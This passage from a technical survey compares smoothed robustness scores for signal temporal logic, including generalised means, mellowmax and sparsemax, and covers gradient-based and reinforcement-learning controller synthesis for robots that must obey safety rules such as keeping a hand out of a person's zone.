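The score they compared against comes from Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. It uses one average when every input is positive and another when any input is not:

```
"and", all inputs positive:  ( (1 + a_1) × ... × (1 + a_m) )^(1/m) − 1
"and", otherwise:            ( min(a_1, 0) + ... + min(a_m, 0) ) / m
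```

The formula for "or" mirrors the one for "and", and the method first scales all signals to lie between −1 and 1. Because the formula checks the signs before averaging, the score always has the same sign as the exact one. The score also rises when a trace keeps the rule at more steps or by wider margins. Its kinks lie where an input crosses zero, which is also where a trace goes from breaking the rule to keeping it.

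The score's size is a poor measure of the margin because it also depends on the trace's length. With distances left in metres, "always outside the zone" scores −0.03/5 = −0.006 on the worked trace. If the hand then waited outside the zone until the trace had 1,000 steps, the same violation would score −0.00003. The gradient shrinks at the same rate, since in a trace of m steps each violating step has a derivative of 1/m and each satisfied step has 0. (The paper states that the gradient is non-zero wherever the score is smooth, but its formula gives satisfied steps of a violated "and" a derivative of zero.) When all inputs are positive, every step has some gradient, and steps with smaller margins get more.

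Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2024), in *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic*, add adjustable exponents. As Damera and colleagues set out the formula, "and" becomes:

```
all inputs positive:   ( (a_1^p + ... + a_m^p) / m )^(1/p)       (geometric mean if p = 0)
otherwise:            −( (|min(a_1, 0)|^q + ... + |min(a_m, 0)|^q) / m )^(1/q)
```

The score approaches the exact one as p goes to minus infinity and q to infinity. With q = 10, the worked trace scores −0.026 on "always outside the zone", and the derivative at step 3 is 0.85, compared with 0.2 for q = 1. In a 1,000-step trace, the derivative would be 0.50 with q = 10 and 0.001 with q = 1, so it shrinks much more slowly with trace length when the exponent is high. For both kinds of mean, the distance from the exact score depends on the inputs, so there is no fixed error bound to subtract.

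Uzun, Elango, Garoche and colleagues propose a continuously differentiable version in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024). The proof above shows that such a score can keep the exact sign only if it is not idempotent.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

Some systems produce degrees of truth between 0 and 1 instead of margins. A neural network's probability that approval has arrived is one example. Fuzzy logic offers many ways to combine such values, and Kogkalidis (2026), in *Backward through Time, Algebraically*, examines how gradients pass through them. He finds three ways in which the gradient disappears. Suppose "always p" has to combine 100 steps, each with a truth value of 0.9:

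| Operator for "and" | Result | Gradient | Kogkalidis's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel: the minimum | 0.9 | all on one step | selection |
| Łukasiewicz: x + y − 1, but never below 0 | 0 | zero everywhere | saturation |
| product: x times y | 0.00003 | about 0.00003 on each step | decay |

Trying another fuzzy operator doesn't help much, because a classical theorem shows that every continuous "and" on this interval that meets the usual axioms is built from pieces of these three types. They all agree with ordinary logic when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and differ only in between, where training takes place.

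Log-sum-exp avoids all three failures because its weights are positive and add up to 1. When all T steps are equal, each gets 1/T of the gradient, which shrinks much more slowly with T than the product's gradient does. But the score shifts as steps are added and can end up with the wrong sign. At sharpness 10, a hand that stays exactly 10 cm outside the zone scores −0.01 on "always outside the zone" after only three steps. The score for "eventually" shifts upward instead, so a margin that stays at −0.1 for three steps scores +0.01, although the event never happened.

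Kogkalidis's remedy is mellowmax, which divides the sum inside the logarithm by the number of inputs:

```
smooth max =  (1/β) ln( (e^(βa_1) + ... + e^(βa_m)) / m )
smooth min = −(1/β) ln( (e^(−βa_1) + ... + e^(−βa_m)) / m )
```

The gradient is the same as for log-sum-exp, and a constant signal now keeps its value at any length. He first tried the softmax mean for both operators but dropped it because, as described above, improving an input can lower the result.

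Mellowmax, however, is not sound. Its maximum can be up to ln(m)/β below the true maximum, but its minimum can be up to the same amount above the true minimum. On the worked trace, "always outside the zone" scores +0.10 because the four good steps outweigh the bad one in the average. Combining mellowmax's maximum with the ordinary log-sum-exp minimum would give the sound log-sum-exp.

Kogkalidis uses the mirror-image pair because it preserves the logical law that "p or q" means the same as "not (not p and not q)". No smoothing can keep that law and also stay at or below the exact score, because if the smoothed minimum is below the exact minimum, the matching smoothed maximum is above the exact maximum. Sound methods avoid this problem by first rewriting the formula so that "not" applies only to predicates.

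His audit covers 16 ways of combining values and automatically searches for counterexamples to each logical law. Only ordinary true-or-false logic passes every test, and it has no gradient. Mellowmax fails associativity, so grouping the steps differently changes the result, as with an average of averages. An implementation has to keep a running count alongside the running sum to get the intended value. The audit shows what gradient each operator produces on a given trace, but it doesn't compare trained agents, so it doesn't show how much any of these laws matters in practice.

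### Long waits and sparsemax

Smoothing that gives every step some gradient handles long waits poorly. Suppose that between steps 3 and 4 of the worked trace the hand waits 5 cm outside the zone. Each waiting step is harmless but gets nearly as large a share of the gradient as the violation. Damera and colleagues (October 2026) instead use sparsemax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to inputs far enough from the extreme.

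For a minimum, the method finds the level θ at which the total shortfall of the inputs below θ equals a chosen number γ. The weight of each input is its share of that shortfall:

```
choose θ so that  max(0, θ − a_1) + ... + max(0, θ − a_m) = γ
w_i        = max(0, θ − a_i) / γ
smooth min = w_1 a_1 + ... + w_m a_m − (γ/2)(1 − w_1² − ... − w_m²)
```

For a maximum, the weights depend on how far each input is above a level, and the last term becomes −(γ/2)(w_1² + ... + w_m² − 1/m). In both cases, the derivative with respect to a_i is w_i, and the result is never above the exact value and at most (γ/2)(1 − 1/m) below it.

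With γ = 0.4, the worst error for five inputs is 0.16, the same as for log-sum-exp at sharpness 10. For witness 4 of the worked trace the level is 0.235. Only steps 2 and 3 lie below it, with weights of 0.34 and 0.66. The whole trace scores −0.136 on strong until. Here is the weight of step 3 in the minimum for witness 4 as the wait gets longer:

| Waiting steps at 5 cm | Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | Sparsemax, γ = 0.4 |
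|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

On the short trace log-sum-exp concentrates more of the gradient on the violation. The order reverses as the wait grows.

In the first of two theorems, Damera and colleagues prove that the sparsemax score of a whole formula never exceeds the exact score, so a positive sparsemax score is a guaranteed margin of satisfaction. An engineer can calculate the largest possible shortfall before seeing any trace. If γ is the same throughout, each until operator adds less than γ to that shortfall, however long its window is.

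The second theorem is about the gradient. If k violating steps all lie at least Δ below every other step, their combined sparsemax weight is at least kΔ/γ, or 1 if that is smaller, no matter how many other steps there are. In the table, one step lies 0.08 below the wait, and 0.08/0.4 gives the limit of 0.20. For log-sum-exp, the paper raises the sharpness with the number of steps to keep the worst error fixed. As steps are added, the weight still falls to zero if the gap Δ is smaller than that error. If the gap is larger, the weight tends to 1, so a sharp enough log-sum-exp would also work. But the gap depends on the trace and isn't known when the sharpness is chosen.

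They checked this on the simulated seven-joint arm beside a person. The weight here is the sum of the derivatives over the steps inside the zone, and the exact score is −0.05 throughout. The two generalised means have exponents p and q:

| Smoothing | Score at 10 s | Weight at 10 s | Weight at 80 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| log-sum-exp | +0.023 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| sound log-sum-exp | −0.177 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
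| generalised mean (0, 1) | −0.0006 | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| generalised mean (−10, 10) | −0.029 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| sparsemax | −0.220 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Plain log-sum-exp gives the wrong sign because the arm waits at the pick position through the whole pick window, so all 51 witnesses tie. The weights also affect the torque gradient. The part of that gradient that passes through the violating steps is the same at both horizons under sparsemax but falls by a factor of 5.4 under log-sum-exp. Sparsemax keeps the full weight on these steps partly because 18 or 19 of them are inside the zone. For a violation at a single step with the same gap, the theorem's formula guarantees a weight of only about 0.19.

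### What the optimiser returned

Damera and colleagues then used each score as a constraint while an optimiser minimised the robot's effort. In their first test, a simulated wheeled robot had to stay out of a red disc until it reached a green one. The optimiser started from a path that cut 1.5 cm into the red disc, and was required only to keep the smoothed score from being negative. With plain log-sum-exp, it returned a path that cut deeper, 5.8 cm into the disc. With both generalised means, the path came almost exactly to the disc's edge. Sound log-sum-exp kept the path 4.5 cm outside the disc, and sparsemax kept it 8.7 cm outside.

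When the required margin was 0.2 m, only the last two methods met it, with exact scores of 0.218 and 0.248 m. Their paths took 1% and 4% more effort than the path from plain log-sum-exp. The generalised mean (−10, 10) reached only 0.141 m, which shows that a method that preserves only the score's sign can miss a required margin.

The runs on the arm started from motions that went 1 or 2 cm into the person's zone, at 16 combinations of pick and handover positions. With sparsemax, the median run first obeyed the rule after one or two updates at horizons of 10, 20 and 40 seconds. With sound log-sum-exp, the median was 4.5 to 6 updates at 10 seconds and 17 to 19.5 at 40 seconds. After 100 updates at the 40-second horizon, the median exact score was about 0.17 with sparsemax and 0.08 to 0.10 with sound log-sum-exp. With plain log-sum-exp it was close to zero, and at least one run ended deeper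 in the zone than it had started.

The generalised mean (−10, 10) was as quick as sparsemax, although its weight falls as the horizon grows. This is probably because it also gives satisfied steps no gradient, so waiting steps shrink its gradient without diverting it elsewhere. The optimiser offsets part of that shrinkage by rescaling each update to a standard length. The speed results therefore favour sparsemax over log-sum-exp, but not clearly over a high-exponent mean. Sparsemax's advantage over that mean is its guaranteed margin.

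The exact minimum also puts the full weight on a violating step at every horizon, but the comparison includes no run that used its gradient, so how much sparsemax gains over the unsmoothed score remains unknown.

Sparsemax also has drawbacks, which Damera and colleagues list. When many steps tie for the minimum, it gives a lower score than sound log-sum-exp with the same worst-case error. On the arm, the sparsemax score was 0.17 (about 3.4 cm) below the exact score, while the log-sum-exp score was 0.13 (about 2.6 cm) below it. Sparsemax therefore rejects any motion whose true margin is less than about 3.4 cm, which could rule out every plan in a tight space. In 3 of 32 runs at 40 seconds, the optimiser never satisfied the sparsemax constraint.

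A step just beyond the threshold has zero weight, so it doesn't influence the optimiser until it becomes critical. In a nested formula, a zero weight at an inner operator also excludes that step from all the outer ones. The score is only once continuously differentiable, and the faster progress was measured only with a solver that uses first derivatives.

The table compares the methods for a rule that a trace breaks at a few steps and keeps at all the others.

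| Smoothing | Sound? | Margin or only the sign? | As the horizon grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (exact score) | yes | exact margin | one step keeps all the gradient |
| log-sum-exp | no | neither | ties at until inflate the score; weight on the violation can fall towards zero |
| sound log-sum-exp | yes | guaranteed margin | same loss of weight; at fixed sharpness the score also gets more cautious |
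| log-sum-exp minimum, softmax-mean maximum | yes | guaranteed margin | same loss of weight at each minimum |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's score | yes | sign | the violation scores closer to zero but stays negative |
| arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | sign | score and gradient shrink in proportion to 1/m |
| generalised mean | yes | sign | the same, but slower with a high exponent q |
| mellowmax | no | neither | a constant signal keeps its score; a short violation averages away |
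| sparsemax | yes | guaranteed margin | error bound and minimum weight on the violation stay fixed |

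## What has direct gradient optimisation achieved in control and robotics?

An optimiser can change the margins of a trace only by changing the commands that a robot receives, or the weights of the neural network that issues them. It therefore needs a differentiable model of the robot's dynamics as well as a smoothed score.

### From the score back to the commands

Let s_t be the robot's state at step t, u_t the command it receives, and f the model, so that s_(t+1) = f(s_t, u_t). Write m_(i,k) for the margin of predicate i at step k. The chain rule gives the effect of one command on the score as a sum over all predicates and all later steps:

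```
d score / d u_t  =  sum over i and k > t of

   ∂ score / ∂ m_(i,k)   ×   ∂ m_(i,k) / ∂ s_k   ×   d s_k / d u_t
      (the formula)           (the predicate)        (the dynamics)
```

In the worked trace, the exact score puts its whole gradient on step 3, but the dynamics spread that gradient over every earlier command. Suppose the samples are one second apart and each command is the hand's velocity away from the zone, so the four commands are −0.3, −0.13, 0.33 and 0.2 m/s. The exact score is the distance at step 3, which equals 0.4 plus the first two commands. Its derivative is therefore 1 with respect to each of those commands and 0 with respect to the other two. Raising the first two by 0.05 changes the distances to 0.4, 0.15, 0.07, 0.4 and 0.6, and the score rises from −0.03 to 0.07.

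If a network chooses the commands, its weights influence all of them, so the software adds up the gradient contributions from every step, a method called backpropagation through time. The dynamics factor is a product with one term per step, which causes problems over long horizons because it can become very large or very small. Over fifty steps, a small change that grows by 10% per step becomes about 117 times larger, while one that shrinks by 10% per step falls to about 0.5% of its original size.

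Real dynamics also contain jumps. In *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, Meng and Fan (2023) simulate a robot whose battery resets to full charge at a charging station. They replace the abrupt reset with a smooth blend of the reset and no-reset cases so that gradients can pass through it, but this means the simulated battery is briefly only partly reset.

The predicate factor can also be missing, because standard collision checkers branch between cases and return no useful derivative. *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) computes distance, overlap and containment between polygons using smooth minima and maxima. A rule such as "outside the zone" can then apply to a gripper's whole outline instead of a single point.

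### One trajectory or a policy for many starts

Trajectory optimisation finds a fixed list of commands for a single starting state, so a new starting state needs a new optimisation. Policy training adjusts a network's weights over many starting states, so most of the computation happens before the robot is switched on. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses a typical training loop, which runs the policy through the model from each starting state, averages the scores, subtracts a penalty for control effort, and backpropagates.

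An average can hide violations, as in the earlier example of nine runs at 0.5 and one at −0.5. Meng and Fan therefore give each run the loss max(0, 0.5 − score). The nine good runs then contribute nothing, and the whole gradient comes from the run that broke the rule. On their simulated driving task, this target of 0.5 gave 95.7% accuracy on new starting states, compared with 78.8% for a target of 0. A target of 0 leaves no room for error when the policy meets a state that it hasn't seen. (The choice of smoothing mattered less. Any log-sum-exp sharpness from 10 to 10,000 gave about 95%, but a sharpness of 1 gave 54%.)

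A policy also needs some memory. An arm that has picked up the part and put it down again looks the same as an arm that never had it, but only the first may enter the zone. A recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, can learn to remember whether the arm has held the part. Meng and Fan instead add variables such as timers to the state. For "never X until Y", adding one variable, the state of the three-state automaton, is enough.

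### Software

STLCG, the library by Leung and colleagues, reads a trace backwards. For "eventually", it keeps the largest margin seen so far and compares it with the next one. It returns the formula's score for the part of the trace starting at each step, because an outer operator may need them all. For "until", it repeats a similar pass for each step at which the second condition could be met.

*STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) replaces this step-by-step reading with masking, a technique from transformer networks. It copies the trace into a table with one column per starting step, blanks out the entries outside the time window, and takes the minimum or maximum of all columns at once, which suits graphics processors (GPUs). On six formulas and traces of up to 512 steps, masking cut computing time on a GPU by about 95% in one version of the library and 85% in the other. It also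 avoids the distortion that arises when the step-by-step method averages the softmax mean again at every step.

The drawback of STLCG++ is its memory use, which grows with the square of the trace's length, or with the cube for the "until" operator. For a 512-step trace, "until" requires more than 100 million entries. On a CPU, one version of STLCG++ took about nine times as long as STLCG on the "until" formula.

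The rule in the worked example doesn't need so much computation. With d_t as the margin from X and y_t as the margin of Y, a single backward pass gives strong until over the whole trace:

```
score from step t = min( d_t, max( y_t, score from step t+1 ) )
```

On the worked trace, the values from step 5 back to step 1 are 0.5, 0.3, −0.03, −0.03 and −0.03. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) uses a recursion of this kind. It subtracts the elapsed time from the rule's window at each step, so the samples can be unevenly spaced, whereas both versions of STLCG assume equal spacing.

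For GradSTL, Chevallier and colleagues define the score and its derivative in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generate the running code from those definitions. They prove that the derivative is correct, which rules out a common source of silent bugs. Their soundness theorem applies only in the limit where the smoothing vanishes, so a log-sum-exp score can still have the wrong sign during training. Their score also compares margins with time offsets, so its size depends on seconds as well as metres.

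### Controllers from 2020 to 2023

Early work used the gradient to produce examples for a network to copy. In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Liu, Mehdipour and Belta (2020) simulated a wheeled robot that had to visit region A or B within ten steps and region C in the next ten, while avoiding an obstacle. A gradient-based optimiser took about two hours to find 500 trajectories that satisfied the rule, and a recurrent network then took two minutes to learn to imitate them. The network succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 test runs with random starting positions and extra obstacles. It needed 0.058 seconds per trajectory, compared with 12.8 seconds for the optimiser. This shows that a small network can learn to reproduce an optimiser's solutions, but the score's gradient was not used to train the network itself.

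Meng and Fan used the gradient to update the weights of controllers for six simulated tasks: driving through junctions, a maze game, two ship-steering tasks, navigation with a limited battery, and reaching with a seven-joint arm. Training used 50,000 starting states and took 2 to 12 hours on one GPU. The controller plans 10 to 25 steps ahead, executes the first command and plans again. They measured accuracy as the share of short segments that satisfy the rule, with one segment starting at each step of the run.

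On ship tracking, navigation and the arm, the controller was 10–40% more accurate at the end of training than reinforcement learning, including a version that used the STL score as its reward. On the simpler tasks, the best reinforcement-learning baseline did about as well as the controller. Meng and Fan suggest that the gradient and the known dynamics explain the gain. The experiment can't separate these two causes, because the reinforcement-learning baselines in this comparison had no model of the dynamics.

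The controller was much less reliable outside its training conditions. When Meng and Fan moved and enlarged the obstacles in the ship-tracking task, only 6% of runs stayed safe. They therefore added a backup policy, which searches over command sequences whenever the predicted trace breaks the rule. With the backup, every run stayed safe, and accuracy rose from 54% to 85%.

### Newer applications

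The 2025 and 2026 experiments extend what the gradient can adjust. In one test by Kapoor and colleagues, a simulated robot had to stay in a target region during a time window and reach a goal. Gradient descent adjusted both the 51-step path and the window, which went from roughly steps 7–42 to steps 20–43. Because the optimiser could make the rule easier to satisfy by shortening the window, the loss penalised short windows. Each gradient step took about 92 microseconds on a laptop.

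Kapoor and colleagues' other robotics test used a diffusion model, which generates a trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. They used the score's gradient to steer the model as it generated 80-step trajectories. With one rule, 52.3% of the trajectories complied, and with another, 62.5% did. They give no rate without this guidance, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A controller that used these trajectories unchecked would often break the rule.

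Chevallier and colleagues optimised a path for a simulated medical robot. The robot had to spend five seconds at a medicine cabinet and five at a patient's bedside, then return to its dock, all within 50 seconds. It also had to obey a speed limit and avoid the furniture. After 500 updates, the path of 50 unevenly spaced samples satisfied the rule. The optimiser moved the samples directly, without a model of the robot's dynamics.

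Luo and colleagues tested their geometric predicates on a simplified two-dimensional manipulation task, in which a shape had to avoid obstacles and end up inside a goal region. The path they show starts out violating these requirements and ends up satisfying them, but they report no success rate and no comparison with another planner. They also used the same gradients to learn margins from 30 demonstrations of a pick-and-place task.

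These examples give little information about "until". Leung and colleagues' demonstration uses the rule "(eventually in A) until (eventually always in B)", and the diffusion test uses "(eventually stay in one region) until (eventually stay in another)". If an "eventually" holds from a later step, it also holds from step 1, so step 1 is always the best step at which to satisfy the second half of the rule. Both rules are therefore equivalent to joining their halves with "and". Leung and colleagues' robot must still visit A before settling in B, because it has to remain in B to the end, but a diffusion trajectory may visit its two regions in either order.

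Meng and Fan's ship-tracking task is a better test. The ship must get back near the centre of the river before a time allowance runs out, and then stay there.

### Mixed-integer programming and sampling

Mixed-integer programming represents a rule exactly. It gives each predicate at each step a variable that must be 0 or 1, and expresses the formula as linear constraints on these variables. If the dynamics and predicates are also linear, a solver can prove that no better trajectory exists, or that no trajectory satisfies the rule, whereas gradient descent can prove neither.

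The drawback is that four predicates over 50 steps need 200 such variables, which have 2^200 possible settings. Solvers can usually discard most of these settings without trying them, but in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the horizon.

The proof also applies only to the problem given to the solver. Meng and Fan's mixed-integer baseline plans straight segments and, for robots with nonlinear dynamics, needs a separate controller to follow them. On the driving task, it reached 83% accuracy, the best of the classical methods, while a network trained on only 800 starting states reached 83.6%. Without its backup, the learned controller also ran 10 to 100 times faster than the classical planners.

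Sampling is a stronger alternative. The cross-entropy method draws random command sequences, keeps the ones with the best scores, and draws new ones near them. It needs no derivatives, so it works with a black-box simulator. In Meng and Fan's tests, it was slightly more accurate than the learned controller on both ship tasks and on navigation, and much less accurate on the other three tasks. Meng and Fan suspect that short horizons and few command variables helped it. With the backup policy, their controller beat the cross-entropy method on every task and was still three times as fast. But the backup policy is a sampling method, so the best results came from combining the two approaches.

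A baseline that used the gradient to optimise one trajectory at a time did poorly in the same tests. Meng and Fan suggest that numerical problems or local optima were the reason.

### Local optima and model error

STL scores have many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though better ones exist elsewhere. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) points out that the min and max operations in these scores make the optimisation non-convex even when every predicate is convex. Smoothing these operations makes the score differentiable but does not remove the local optima.

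Either keeping the hand further out at step 3 or gripping the part by step 2 would repair the worked trace. Gripping earlier doesn't change the exact score until the grip margin at step 2 rises from −1 to above −0.03. Gradient descent therefore moves the hand, even if an earlier grip would take less effort.

The starting trajectory often determines which solution the optimiser finds. Leung and colleagues note that when a rule requires visiting several regions in any order, the order in the solution depends on the starting trajectory. Luo and colleagues found that the optimisation can stall when symmetry makes the gradients at different steps nearly identical, and that small random perturbations restart it.

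Another remedy is to start from many trajectories at once, which GPUs can do quickly. *STL-SVPIO* (2026) and *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) combine STL gradients with Stein variational methods, which improve a population of candidates while pushing them apart. More starting points raise the chance of finding a good solution but don't guarantee that no better one exists.

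Model errors are a separate problem, because the gradient improves a score computed from the simulated trace. If the real arm travels 5% further than the model predicts, a one-metre approach ends 5 cm too close to the zone. A policy that observes the real state can correct such errors as they build up, but a fixed list of commands can't. In both cases, a positive score protects the real run only if it is larger than the remaining error.

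### Violations between samples

The score covers only the sampled times, so it can miss a hand that enters and leaves the zone between two samples. A hand that moves at up to 1 m/s and is sampled ten times a second can travel 10 cm between samples. Chevallier and colleagues note that the choice of sampling times can change whether the rule counts as satisfied, and they sample more densely where a violation is more likely.

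A wider margin can rule out entry into the zone between samples if the hand's top speed has a known limit. For example, if the hand can travel at most 10 cm between samples and is at least 5 cm outside the zone at two neighbouring samples, it can't have entered the zone between them, because getting in and back out would take more than 10 cm of travel. In general, the required margin is half the distance that the hand can travel between samples. This is added to the margin for model error, so 5 cm for sampling and 2 cm for the model make 7 cm. The wider margin also excludes some safe plans that pass close to the zone.

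For "never X until Y", the required margin must hold up to and including the first sample that shows a firm grip, because the grip may have closed at any time since the previous sample and the hand must stay out until then. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses the problem in the planner itself by aiming for compliance at all times instead of only at the samples.

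### Barrier functions

A barrier function limits the commands directly. Its value b depends on the state and is non-negative wherever the robot is allowed to be. The controller may only choose commands for which b falls no faster than α times its current value. If b is the hand's distance from the zone and α is 2 per second, the hand may approach at up to 0.8 m/s from 40 cm away and 0.1 m/s from 5 cm away, and at the edge it may not approach at all. At each step, a quadratic program (a small optimisation problem) finds the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed.

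In their 2020 experiment, Liu and colleagues placed such a filter after the network, which let the robot avoid obstacles absent from the training data. *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2023) made the quadratic program the last layer of the network. The program's solution is differentiable, so the STL gradient passes through it and training can also adjust the barriers. For "reach this region within two seconds", the barrier starts as an enlarged region that contains the robot and shrinks to the true region by the deadline.

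One experiment used a network with a barrier layer to control a simulated robot that had to visit two regions in separate time windows and avoid two obstacles. The average score was positive from the first training iteration. Without the barrier layer, the same network needed about 150 iterations to reach a positive average score, and its final score was lower because the robot took unnecessarily wide detours around the obstacles.

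The guarantee applies only to formulas without the until operator or nested temporal operators, and any region that the robot must reach, or avoid from some later time, has to be circular. The simulated robot could accelerate without limit, whereas a real motor may be too weak to brake as hard as a barrier requires. The proof also assumes that the constraints hold continuously, but the program recomputed the command only every 0.1 seconds, a gap that Liu and colleagues left to future work. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) lets some of the barrier coefficients vary with the robot's current state, while the 2023 version fixed them at the start of each run.

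An engineer can still use an ordinary barrier for "never X until Y" by combining it with the automaton. The barrier around the zone stays active in the "waiting" state and switches off when the automaton enters the "released" state. This enforces the prohibition whatever the network proposes, as long as the grip sensor is reliable and the motors can follow the commands.

### How far the evidence reaches

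All of these experiments ran in simulation. They don't measure how friction, communication delays or an unpredictable person would affect compliance. The rules were also short and simple:

| Experiment | What the gradient adjusted | Steps judged at once | Regions and limits in the rule | Does until impose an order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues, planning | one path | 79 | 4 | no |
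| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | example paths for a policy | 20 | 4 | no until |
| Meng and Fan | policy | 10–25 | 9 for the arm | yes, in ship tracking |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | policy and barriers | 50 | 4 | no until |
| Kapoor and colleagues, planning | one path and a time window | 51 | 2 | no until |
| Kapoor and colleagues, diffusion | generated paths | 80 | 2 | no |
| Chevallier and colleagues | one path | 50 | 7 | no until |

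Meng and Fan's test runs lasted up to 500 steps, but the rule applied to short segments of each run, so the runs don't show that a policy can keep a condition in force for 500 steps.

Direct gradients are therefore a good choice when an accurate, differentiable model exists, the horizon is a few dozen steps and the rule involves only a handful of regions. Training then moves hours of computation out of the control loop and gives high but imperfect compliance. If a violation would injure someone, the learned controller still needs a barrier or another run-time check.

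## How are temporal rules used when the environment cannot be differentiated?

Many environments have no usable derivative, for example because the simulator is a black box or because forces jump when a foot hits the ground. Reinforcement learning can still train an agent in these environments, since it needs only a number for each trace.

### The policy-gradient identity

Let P(τ) be the probability that the policy produces trace τ, R(τ) the reward for that trace, and π(a_t | s_t) the probability of action a_t in state s_t. Training should raise J, the expected reward. Its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters takes two lines:

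```
∇J = sum over τ of  R(τ) ∇P(τ)  =  sum over τ of  P(τ) R(τ) ∇ln P(τ)
   = expected value of  R(τ) × ( ∇ln π(a_1|s_1) + ... + ∇ln π(a_n|s_n) )
```

The first line uses ∇P = P ∇ln P. The second splits ln P(τ) into one term for each action and one for each response of the environment. The environment's terms don't depend on the policy's parameters, so their gradients are zero.

The reward R only multiplies a gradient, so it does not need to be differentiable. R can be the rule's exact robustness, which is not differentiable everywhere, or just a pass-or-fail result.

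A graded score still helps. Training software usually subtracts the average reward of a batch of runs, so that better-than-average runs become more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that in one run the arm goes 3 cm into the zone before it has the part, and in another it goes 50 cm in. Their robustness scores are −0.03 and −0.5, with an average of −0.265, so training favours the first run. With pass or fail, both runs score −1, the difference from the average is zero, and the agent learns nothing. The exact score is already graded, so this benefit doesn't require smoothing. (Some methods do differentiate the score even in reinforcement learning. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) introduces a smoothed robustness for that reason.)

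The drawback is that the gradient estimates are noisy, because a single score multiplies the gradient terms of every action in the trace, including actions that didn't affect the result. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) illustrates this with a car that brakes from 10 m/s and must stop in a parking area without driving onto the grass beyond it. Any deceleration between 2.5 and 5 m/s² works. Below 2.5 m/s², braking harder raises the expected reward so little that noise can push the learner towards softer braking instead.

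### A test of what the derivative adds

Bozkurt and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the two benefits. They make an LTL automaton differentiable by giving each predicate a probability of being true, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is its margin. The automaton can then be in several states at once, each with a weight. With margins in centimetres, a hand 3 cm inside the zone moves 95% of the weight on "waiting" to "violated", while a hand 2 cm inside moves 88%, so the optimiser has a gradient to follow.

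They trained four simulated robots. The three legged ones had to keep their torsos above a critical height, return to a safer height again and again, and speed up and then stop. Two of the algorithms, SHAC and AHAC, backpropagate through short stretches of the simulation. The other two, PPO and SAC, treat the simulator as a black box. (PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update changes the policy.)

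On a cart with a hinged pole, SHAC and AHAC reached a reward above 0.8, roughly an 80% chance of satisfying the rule, within 20 million steps. After 100 million steps, all five SAC runs and one of the five PPO runs had still learned nothing useful. When the team replaced the smooth reward with a true-or-false one, SHAC and AHAC mostly did worse than PPO and SAC. The team saw no difference between the two rewards for PPO and SAC.

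This is what the identity predicts about derivatives, but it also shows that a graded reward doesn't always help. Unlike robustness, the probabilities flatten out a few centimetres from the boundary, so a hand 50 cm inside the zone gets practically the same label as one 40 cm inside. This probably explains why PPO gained nothing.

### What the agent has to remember

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A temporal rule breaks this assumption, because what the agent may do now depends on what happened earlier.

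The policy therefore needs memory, and so does the critic, a second network that predicts future reward from the current state. Without memory, the critic makes the same prediction whether or not the arm has held the part, so it is wrong in at least one case. PPO uses a critic to reduce noise, while methods such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, depend entirely on such predictions.

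One remedy is to add a window of recent history to the state. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) did this in early work on STL rewards. A window works well for rules such as "visit the charger every 20 steps", but poorly for "never X until Y", because Y may have happened at any earlier time. If the window covers 30 steps and the arm gripped the part 31 steps ago, the state no longer shows that the hand may enter.

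The three-state automaton avoids this problem, but its state doesn't record how close the hand came to the zone, so a critic can't use it to predict the final robustness. The agent needs running values to make that prediction.

### Two numbers are enough for "never X until Y"

Let d_t again be the margin from X at step t and y_t the margin of Y. The agent keeps the lowest margin from X so far and the value of the best witness so far:

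```
low_t   = min( low_(t-1), d_t )                   starting from +infinity
best_t  = max( best_(t-1), min( y_t, low_t ) )    starting from -infinity
score_t = max( low_t, best_t )
```

The last line is the robustness of the weak-until rule on the trace up to step t. For strong until, the score is best_t alone. Unlike the backward pass in the previous section, this calculation can run while the agent acts. On the worked trace it gives:

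| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest margin from X so far | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Best witness so far | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Score so far | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Change in score | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The signs of the two numbers also give the automaton's state. If the best witness is positive, the rule is released. If it is negative, the rule is waiting while the lowest margin is positive and violated once that margin is negative.

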